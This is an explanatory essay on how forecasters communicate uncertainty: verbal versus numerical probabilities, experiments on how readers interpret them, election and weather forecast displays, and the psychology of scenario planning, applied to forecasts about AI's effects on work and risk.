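The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, prints a scale like Kent's in its reports. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers follow it. They showed 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors meant. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could open the scale whenever they liked, and others always saw the numerical range beside each probability word.

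| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading without a range in the sentence | Median reading with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Answers varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Letting participants open the scale helped only a little, but putting the range in the sentence cut the share of readings outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may overstate the confusion, because the researchers created double negatives when they reworded some sentences to include those terms. For example, participants read that it was very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent".

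The pattern also held outside Illinois, where that experiment took place. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers also seldom look up the definitions. In one of Budescu's online surveys, people opened the scale that defines the terms only about one time in eight.

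Budescu thinks the panel is partly to blame, because it chose definitions more extreme than ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new definitions on how Americans said they used the words, then compared them with British and Australian readings of the panel's sentences. About 40% of these readings matched the new definitions, up from 26% for the panel's own, but most readers would still misunderstand.

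If people read reports about AI the same way, a reassurance that some disaster is "very unlikely" and a warning that one is "very likely" will both sound weaker than intended.

### Why a "may" is never wrong

Vague words also protect a forecaster from being proved wrong. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of a confident forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If no aliens come, the forecast is still correct, because "may" includes "may not".

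The 1951 estimate has the same fault. "Serious possibility" can't be scored, so the board could learn nothing from having used it. Kent's 65%, by contrast, would get a Brier score of 0.42, because the invasion of Yugoslavia never happened. His most sceptical colleague's 20% would get 0.04, which is much better, though one result proves little.

Kent suspected that this was part of the attraction. He wrote that when an estimate is difficult, analysts, including himself, look for an expression that seems to have a definite meaning but absolves them of responsibility for it. Vague wording also hurts forecasters who aren't avoiding responsibility, because they never get the feedback that could make them better calibrated.

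### Do numbers add real information?

A sceptic might still doubt that numbers help. If world affairs are too messy for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% one, then rounding either figure to "likely" removes only noise. Rounding might even help by restraining overconfident forecasters.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into a few categories and replaced each one with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Then they measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

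| Forecasters | Seven official US intelligence terms | Three levels (low, medium, high) | Two levels (above or below 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original errors were so small. Someone who gives 98% to an event that then happens scores 0.0004. Rounded to 75%, that forecast scores 0.0625. A few questions also raise the average, and the superforecasters' median loss with two levels was 142%. Still, the best forecasters lost the most in every column. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that rounding discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters".

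The first column partly supports the poets, because most forecasters lost less than 1% with a well-designed set of seven terms. But this calculation assumes that readers know the scale and take each term to mean the middle of its range. The climate studies show that readers often do not, so the loss in practice is probably larger.

People can benefit from precision without being mathematicians. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability, worked in teams or answered many questions could make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. Even the average superforecaster could reliably use only about eleven categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide, so a gap between 62% and 64% in a superforecaster's estimates probably means little.

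It is less certain how far this applies to AI, because people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The study can't show whether anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance that AI will replace most office work by 2035.

### The case for words

Intelligence officials have often complained that numbers suggest a precision that does not exist. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading textbook whose author asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". But a degree of belief measures conviction, so greater conviction is at least part of the answer. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) offers better support for the worry. In its experiments with national security professionals, people who had to produce numbers became more overconfident, especially those who were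 poor at estimating. However, decision-makers who received numbers became more cautious about risky actions.

Words can also suit vague evidence. Budescu and colleagues explain that the climate panel chose words partly because its scientists disagreed about the probabilities, and a word such as "likely" could cover several opinions. But Budescu's team suspects that readers' interpretations of the word often differ more than the scientists' opinions did.

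People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite several studies that found this mismatch, and another in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts in the US National Weather Service's tweets used words. Speakers prefer words partly because they are easier to produce than a number, but the listener then has to guess what number the speaker means.

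The best argument for words may be that they can convey advice. Suppose a translator asks whether AI will take over most of her work within five years, and a friend thinks the chance is 30%. The friend could describe that 30% as "a real chance", which suggests that she should retrain, or as "doubtful", which suggests that she can stay in her current work. Experiments by Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, support this. Words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numbers did the opposite.

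A friend may well want to advise, but an intelligence analyst or a scientific panel is supposed to leave the decision to someone else, so for them the hidden advice is a fault. Kent had noticed this too. He thought a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, but his own scale required him to call it "improbable", which he thought would make it sound negligible.

### A word with its range

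Budescu recommends giving both a word and a range, such as "likely (65–75%)", and letting authors narrow the standard range when their evidence allows it. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. In a 2019 test of the US intelligence scale, readers' agreement with the official definitions averaged 66% when the ranges were in brackets in the text and 32% when there were no ranges. Putting the ranges in a pop-up or a separate window did not substantially help.

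None of the climate experiments gave readers a range without a word, so they could not show whether the word had any effect. Mandel and Irwin added that comparison. Their 1,202 participants read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians, which described an outcome as "likely" or "unlikely", as a 60–90% or 10–40% chance (NATO's definitions of those words), or in both ways. Among participants who had seen NATO's full scale beforehand, 40% of those given only the word named a probability within the right range, compared with 69% of those given only the range. Adding the word to the range made no difference.

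Among participants who saw only words, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". More than a third of them answered about 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only the range. Many may have meant "I don't know", as people often do when they say "fifty-fifty". Even when they could see the range, about three in ten people gave a number outside it.

Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations may not need words for chances. They also cite a 2016 medical study in which patients overestimated the risk of side effects far more when the leaflet added the word "common" to an effect's frequency. Some readers may still get little from a number alone. In *Posting environmental risk* (2025), a study of social media messages, numerical detail made warnings seem more informative to people who were good with numbers, but not to others.

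An AI forecast with a good probability range is still partly unclear if nobody has defined the event. Budescu and colleagues cite the panel's statement that a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current was very unlikely. Readers who agree on the probability may still disagree about what counts as large. If a forecast gave "significant labour displacement" a 20–30% chance, readers could likewise disagree about what counts as significant.

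## Why do sound forecasts look wrong, and how can a range be shown better?

A forecast can give a clear number for a well-defined event and still look wrong afterwards. On the last day of the 2016 American presidential campaign, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning. When she lost, many people concluded that the forecast had failed, although it had given Donald Trump nearly three chances in ten.

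People judge a forecast right or wrong by checking which side of 50% it was on and whether the event happened. Tetlock and Gardner call this mistake the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy. In one of their examples, from 2012, prediction markets (where people bet on events) gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld it, and a New York Times journalist declared that the market had been wrong. But if every event that a market gave a 75% chance happened, its estimates would be too low.

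Fear of this kind of blame gives forecasters one more reason to prefer phrases such as "a serious possibility".

### What one outcome can tell

A single outcome does carry some information. Suppose forecaster A gives a 5% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by a certain date, and forecaster B gives 40%. We can compare them afterwards by dividing the probability A gave to what happened by the probability B gave to it. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio.

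| Outcome | Probability A gave it | Probability B gave it | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves the problem | 5% | 40% | B, by 8 to 1 |
| AI does not solve it | 95% | 60% | A, by about 1.6 to 1 |

Someone who marks forecasts by whether they are above or below 50% would miss all of this. A and B both thought a solution was unlikely, so they would get the same mark whatever happened.

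The ratio measures how far an observer should change their mind. Someone who began by trusting A over B by 2 to 1 should trust B over A by 4 to 1 if AI solves the problem, and A over B by a little over 3 to 1 if it does not. The first outcome shifts trust much more than the second because A took a much bigger risk. A would need about five similar questions on which the event did not happen to make up for one on which it did.

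A single miss therefore matters when one forecaster called the outcome nearly impossible and another did not. If a rival said 50% and the event does not happen, the evidence favours the rival by only 1.7 to 1 over a forecaster who said 70%, but by 50 to 1 over one who said 99%. A forecast of 100% is proved wrong. Smaller disagreements need a long record. If events happen 70% of the time, it takes about 100 questions, on average, before the evidence favours by 8 to 1 someone who always says 70% over someone who always says 60%.

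The choice of questions can distort this comparison. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, and has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If journalists write only about the one that happened, a good forecaster will look bad. Related questions are also less informative than they seem, because twenty forecasts that all depend on the speed of AI progress can fail together, just as polls in different states can all err in the same direction.

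### One forecast, two headlines

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example of a forecast that can look either cautious or bold. A model predicts that a candidate will get 52% of the two-party vote, with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a miss) of 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result has a 68% chance of falling between 50% and 54%, and a 95% chance of falling between 48% and 56%. Many journalists would call this a statistical tie. But the candidate wins with anything above 50%, which is one standard error below the prediction. Because 84% of a bell curve lies above that point, the same forecast gives the candidate an 84% chance of winning.

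Now suppose the candidate gets 49.9%. The predicted vote share was off by only 2.1 points, which is a small error. Yet the forecast looks badly wrong, because the forecaster had made the loser a five-to-one favorite.

A forecaster who finds 84% too bold might try to fix it by admitting more uncertainty. This doesn't help much.

| Standard error | Chance of winning with a predicted 52% | 95% range for the vote share |
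|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 84% | 48–56% |
| 3 points | 75% | 46–58% |
| 4 points | 69% | 44–60% |
| 8 points | 60% | 36–68% |

To lower a candidate's chance of winning from 84% to 60% just by widening the range of possible results, a forecaster has to allow for landslides that nobody expects. Gelman tentatively concludes that a forecaster who doubts the 84% should instead move the predicted vote share closer to 50%. For example, a predicted share of 51% with a standard error of 3 percentage points gives a 63% chance of winning.

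A sound forecast of a date can also look wrong. If a forecaster's best estimate for AI replacing most office work is the end of 2033, with a standard error of two years, a bell curve gives an 84% chance that it happens by the end of 2035. If it happens in February 2036, the best estimate was off by about two years, but anyone who remembers only "84% by 2035" will say that the forecaster got it wrong.

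Even a 50% forecast can draw criticism. After the 2024 presidential election, Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote that forecasters had given up, because they put the race at about 50–50 and Trump then won every swing state. Gelman replied that the National Weather Service has not given up when it forecasts a 50% chance of rain, nor has a bookmaker who offers even odds on two well-matched teams. He also pointed out that an even chance of winning does not mean the result will be close. Before the vote, forecasters had said that an ordinary polling error could give either candidate all seven swing states.

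Gelman's argument is stronger, though some people do say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. One way to tell whether a 50% forecast is informed is to look at the forecaster's other numbers. In 2020 Gelman thought Joe Biden's chance of winning South Dakota was close to 1%. If a forecaster gives 1% there and 50% in a swing state, voters learn that the swing state's result is much less certain.

### What people make of a win probability

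Two experiments tested how the public responds to a forecast given as a vote share or as a chance of winning. In the first, reported in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 4,151 Americans saw a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share of the candidate they would favour, some saw that candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. The researchers matched the two figures, so that 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning, and then asked participants to estimate both.

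| What participants saw | Average estimate of the vote share | Average estimate of the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a candidate's probability of winning expected a landslide. Some had confused that probability with the candidate's share of the vote. Of those who saw only the probability, about 9% gave a vote share within one percentage point of it. People who saw the vote share underestimated the favourite, and thought a candidate with an 87% chance of winning had a chance not far from even. Adding a margin of error to the vote share made no difference to any answer.

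Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in this experiment were underconfident, because they estimated an 87% chance as 70%. He is right about their estimates of the chance, but the researchers are right about the margin. Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen found much the same in their own experiments. In one from 2016, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed she would get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. Urminsky stresses that neither format is safe by itself.

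It is harder to tell whether such forecasts keep people at home on election day. In the second experiment, Westwood and his co-authors had 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team. Players then gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning that the researchers had set at random. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and moving it 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share, which varied only between 40% and 60%.

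If real voters behaved like this, forecasts could have changed the result in 2016, when Clinton lost three states by less than a point each. But the effect doesn't appear when people are asked whether they will really vote. In the first experiment, about 93% said they would, whichever forecast they saw. Urminsky and Shen pooled four of their own studies, with 854 people, and found no significant effect on the intention to vote. Messing replies that saying you will vote takes no effort, and that a survey can't detect a drop if almost everyone says yes.

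*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) used another voting game and found instead that people voted more as their candidate's chances improved. With one type of chart, about 9% voted when their candidate had a 15% chance of winning nationally, 65% when the chance was 45%, and 97% when it was 85%. Unlike the races in the earlier game, the race in the participant's own state was always even, and the researchers warn against applying their turnout results to real elections. There is good evidence that win probabilities distort people's idea of the margin, but it is still unclear whether they lower turnout.

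### Thirty per cent of what?

People can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that at least a little rain will fall on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. Most of the others thought it would rain 30% of the time or in 30% of the region, so they were sure it would rain. Answering in their own words, several people said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 out of every 100 clouds would be black.

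Experience helped only slightly. The Dutch had seen such forecasts since 1975, but their meteorological institute explained 30–70% on its website as rain "in some places". In Italy, a meteorologist told the researchers that journalists turn the percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

The confusion had little effect on what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought it was about time and 51% for those who thought it was about region. Such confusion can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and his co-authors describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many thought this meant something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He then began telling patients that three to five out of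 every ten patients have a problem, and they seemed less anxious.

Readers can make similar mistakes with a 30% chance that AI will replace most office work by 2035. Some may think that AI will take over 30% of office work, and others that 30% of experts expect it to take over most. The psychiatrist's solution is harder to apply here, because there will be only one 2035. A forecaster can say "in 30 out of 100 runs of my model", or "of all the things I call 30% likely, about 30% happen", but these describe the model or the forecaster's record. Saying "3 in 10" adds nothing unless the forecaster also says three in ten of what, which many people in the rain study left out when asked to explain the forecast.

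### Numbers in weather forecasts

Weather research has the most encouraging results. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) reviews experiments in which people who saw a numerical probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw a single predicted value. People with and without a college education benefited equally. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) also found that people generally made better decisions when given some measure of uncertainty, though the best measure depended on the situation.

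Giving the probability of freezing helps people decide what to do. Suppose a town can salt its roads for $1,000, and ice on unsalted roads would cost it $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. If the forecast is only "low of 34°F", just above freezing, the town can't tell whether that chance is 5% or 40%, so it doesn't know whether to salt. A hospital with more to lose from an icy road could use the same probability forecast and salt at a lower chance of freezing.

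People can learn to use probabilities without much schooling. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal maths training chose crops, then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or dry year. The farmers' choices improved as they played.

These benefits have limits. In two studies of tornado warnings, maps with probabilities made people more willing to protect themselves when the chance was above about 50% or 60%, but made little difference below that. Forecasters of AI catastrophe mostly discuss chances in that lower range.

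### Drawing the range

A picture of a range can mislead people who would have understood it in numbers. Some readers take the picture for a map or chart of something definite, which Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error. The US National Hurricane Center draws a widening cone around a storm's predicted path, and the storm's actual path should stay inside it about two-thirds of the time. Some people think that places outside the cone are safe, and others that the storm will do more damage as the cone widens. In an earlier experiment by Savelli and Joslyn, some people who saw a bracket around a predicted temperature took its ends for the day's high and the night's low. A reader could similarly take an AI forecast of "2027 to 2050" to mean that the change will begin in 2027 and finish in 2050.

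A quantile dot plot replaces the range with a small number of dots, each representing the same probability. Here is the invented forecast for office work in that form, with each dot representing a 5% chance.

| 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ●● | ●●●●●● | ●●●● | ●● | ●● | ●● | ●● |

To find the chance that it will have happened by the end of 2035, the reader counts the dots up to that point and gets 14 out of 20, or 70%. The reader can also easily see both the peak in 2030 and the 12 dots that come later.

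In the best-known trial of dot plots, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to leave for a bus stop, and paid them according to how well they did. Participants saw predicted arrival times as text, intervals, curves, dot plots or a single time. Those with 50-dot plots earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker could expect, about 5 percentage points more than those with only a single time. Those with text did less well, and their results depended on which probability the text mentioned. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every bus in the trial had a different average arrival time, so a perfect reasoner who knew the set of buses could have worked out the whole distribution from the average alone. The dot plots therefore helped people use information that, in theory, the simplest display already contained.

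Dot plots need a caption. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) found that people saw dot plots as fuzzier than smooth curves until somebody explained the dots, and as more concrete afterwards. In another study, 12 of 13 people interviewed about election charts thought marks such as dots stood for real things, including votes, districts and polls.

Other designers show possible outcomes one at a time, as an animation. Viewers see the event happen in some frames and not in others, which gives them a feel for how often it would happen. Alex Kale, Matthew Kay and Jessica Hullman compared such animations with intervals, curves and dot plots in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020). They expected people to do better when the chart did not show the average, because viewers would have to pay attention to the uncertainty. Many people instead guessed how far apart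 the averages were and turned that distance into a probability, even when they could have counted frames.

Journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) said that some newsrooms deliberately leave uncertainty bands off their election poll charts because the bands for several parties overlap so much that nobody can follow the lines.

No single format did best across these studies. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study on ice thickness in which three kinds of chart and a plain sentence ("30% chance of ice >1 m thick") led to similar decisions. The sentence is much easier to produce and fits in a newspaper column. People's preferences are a poor guide to which format works best, because people tend to like familiar ones. In one study, the charts they found easiest were not the ones they read most accurately.

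### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often leave out uncertainty for fear of seeming less credible. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments testing this fear, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They gave people facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. A numerical range reduced trust very little, while vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced it more. The experiments used facts about the present, so the results may not apply fully to forecasts.

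In a 2018 study of predictions, mostly about sport, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice. A forecaster can apparently say "I'm confident that the chance is about 70%" without losing respect.

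Too much detail may still reduce trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which people's trust rose as they saw more models, then levelled off and fell as the display became more complicated.

The result seems to affect people's trust in a forecast more than the format does. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023) showed people in 15 states real forecasts for governors' races during the 2022 midterm elections. The forecasts favoured the winner in all of these states except Nevada. Where the forecast had favoured the winner, trust rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after the result. In Nevada, trust was about 0.3 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been if the forecast had favoured the winner. When people explained why they trusted the forecast, they mentioned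 that it had matched the result in 38% of answers and considered the probability it had given in fewer than 1%.

The 2024 experiments show the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy even more plainly. Yang's team invented ten presidential elections and made the results fit the forecasts, so that candidates with a 75% chance won about three-quarters of the time. After each result, participants chose which of several imaginary forecasting websites to use next. The sites' forecasts were equally good and differed only in how they were displayed, but participants were more likely to leave a site after its favourite lost.

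| Participants | Choice of website by the last election |
|---|---|
| 300 | Text 44%, dot plot 37%, intervals 18% |
| 119 | Dot plot 66%, animated dot plot 34% |
| 79 | Text 56%, dot plot 44% |

Text did best by a small margin, though people's stated trust in the formats differed much less than their choices did. The researchers also tried marking the actual result on the original chart to show that the forecast had allowed for it, but on average this made little or no difference. Intervals had done well before the election in the 2022 study, so the ranking of formats seems to depend on the setting.

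### What carries over to AI forecasts

All these trials used weather, buses, elections, sport or facts about the present. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) comes closest to AI. In that study, people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain an AI system was about its predictions, for example on German credit records. It did not test forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2035.

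Some of the advice probably carries over anyway, because it concerns how people read numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts would work well as a plot of twenty dots, with about five by the end of 2028, ten by 2030 and at least two after 2050. Readers who saw the dots after 2050 would find it harder to treat the forecast as a fixed date, as some have treated AI 2027. For elections, Hullman has suggested starting with the two ends of the range and what would have to happen to reach each one. She worries that readers who see a very wide range may decide that the forecaster knows nothing, and AI ranges are often wider than electoral ones.

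The biggest difference is that results arrive much more slowly. Yang's participants saw ten elections in about twenty minutes, but people who read a forecast for 2035 will wait years for one result. Forecasters who want a fairer test need to publish many shorter-range forecasts as well, including the ones that seem too dull to report.

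## Do detailed scenarios clarify AI futures or mislead?

People want stories about the future because a probability can't show them how the world would get to 2035, or what an office would be like by then. Planners have written such stories since the 1950s, and many think the practice makes organisations wiser. Psychologists who have tested it are less sure, because a good story changes how likely its ending seems.

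### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to think about war between two nuclear powers, which had never happened, and he thought officials could reason from invented histories instead of real ones. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites the definition Kahn later published with Anthony Wiener, in which a scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and on the points where somebody has to decide.

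Companies took up the method, and the oil company Shell made it famous. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and Shell's other planners developed several scenarios. In some, the oil-producing states restricted supply, and in another there was no crisis and growth continued. The scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and the supply of oil, and didn't include the war that set off the embargo of October 1973. But when the embargo came, Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption of that kind.

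The Shell story is weaker evidence for scenario planning than it sounds. Shell's scenarios included both a crisis and no crisis, so almost any outcome would have resembled one of them. People also retell the story because the embargo happened. To judge the method, we would need to know how many companies ran a similar exercise and gained nothing.

### How an exercise runs

Scenario planners usually hold a workshop with a small group of experts. In an invented example, a college that trains office workers has to plan its courses up to 2035.

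The staff first list everything that could affect office work, from wages to privacy law. Then they pick the speed of AI progress and employers' willingness to hand work over to AI, because these two factors matter most and are hardest to predict. Combining fast or slow progress with willing or reluctant employers gives four possible worlds.

| | Employers hand work over quickly | Employers hold back |
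|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | Most office jobs disappear within a few years | AI could do most of the work, but people still do it |
| Slow AI progress | Firms cut staff too early and rehire some of them | Offices change about as much as they did in the 2010s |

Next they write a story of how the present could lead to each box. Some planners work backwards, assuming one box has come true and asking what must have happened beforehand. The staff then test their plans against every story. A two-year bookkeeping course would do badly in the top left box, while a course in how to check AI-prepared accounts might do well in three of the four. Finally, they look for early warning signs of which story is unfolding, such as large employers no longer hiring beginners.

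Abdelwahed and his co-authors list what planners expect of a good set of scenarios. Each scenario should be possible, free of contradictions, and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation believes. The scenarios should also differ in structure rather than being variations on one theme. Planners usually treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, which a reader could easily take to mean equally likely. For the college, that reading would give each box a 25% chance, although nobody has argued for that figure.

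A workshop also has time for only three to five scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that produces one scenario for every outcome its rules allow within a set number of events. Starting from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, and allowing five events, it produced eight scenarios. Five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario, including all three pairs that actually did over the next five years. The researchers published the program in 2026 and already knew about the wars, so this was not a real forecast, but it does show that a computer can cover more futures than a workshop.

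### The case for scenarios

Kees van der Heijden, who also worked as a planner at Shell, made perhaps the best argument for scenarios. He described planners in the mainframe computer business who forecast the total demand for computing well but didn't foresee that much of it would go to small machines on people's desks. Their forecast was little help to a company making the wrong product. Someone could likewise predict how much businesses will spend on AI in 2030 without knowing whether they will use it to help their staff or to replace them.

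Scenarios can also make people prepare for things they would otherwise dismiss. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes how American agencies had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. That same year, officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack, and found that hospitals could not cope with a sudden rush of patients. The finding was useful however unlikely the attack was, because an ordinary epidemic could expose the same weakness.

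Contrasting scenarios should also help people who would otherwise consider only the most likely future, but according to Abdelwahed and his co-authors, the evidence that scenario planning reduces such biases is mixed. Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers who see several scenarios often fixate on one anyway.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. If A has a 20% chance, and B has a 50% chance if A happens, then the chance of both is 10%. So each detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers its probability, or at best leaves it unchanged.

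Readers often feel that added detail makes a scenario more likely. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations that year. They also asked the analysts about oil and students about a flood.

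| Event in 1983 | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| A complete break in US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (with an invasion of Poland) |
| A 30% fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% (with a dramatic rise in oil prices) |
| A flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1% (with a Californian earthquake as the cause) |

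The professionals judged the narrower event to be more than three times as likely as the broader one. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which estimate was further off. The group that read the story may have found it too convincing. But the other group may have put the chance of a break too low because they didn't think of Poland, in which case the story was a useful reminder.

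The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that the error disappears when researchers ask about frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support Gigerenzer. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did.

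Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also make the error when they bet. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green made it seem more typical of a mostly green die.

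The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the Istanbul result to futurists, who might be producing "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". But writers also have an honest reason to include details. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3–12%, although it is more likely to be wrong.

### What happens when people list more possibilities

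In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, *s*. The judged probability that A will happen rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, that cannot both happen, then according to the theory *s*(A) is at most *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂). Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities the general description did not bring to mind, so they tend to give the parts a higher total probability than the whole. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a 58% chance that an American's death was due to natural causes. Others gave separate figures for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

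Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples of an event could make it seem less likely rather than more likely. Still, people may give a lower probability for "an AI catastrophe" than the total they would give if asked separately about engineered viruses, war between AI-armed states, a takeover by AI systems and any other cause.

In experiments described by the economics website Econlib (2006), Tetlock tested something similar on his political experts, using the method that scenario consultants sell to businesses. He had them imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average, so anyone who bet on every outcome at those odds would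 be sure to lose money.

The experts' forecasts also got worse, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, and foxes, who are more open-minded and usually forecast better. In these experiments, foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. They may have found it easiest to supply each story with convincing details, while the hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories. When Tetlock and his colleagues later trained people for their forecasting tournament, one course taught them to imagine more futures but also to check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%.

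### Ten likely steps

Under the conjunction rule, each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

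Critics of AI scenarios can go wrong when they multiply the probabilities of the steps, because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If fast AI progress drives most of the scenario, a step that looks 80% likely today might be 95% likely once those earlier steps have happened.

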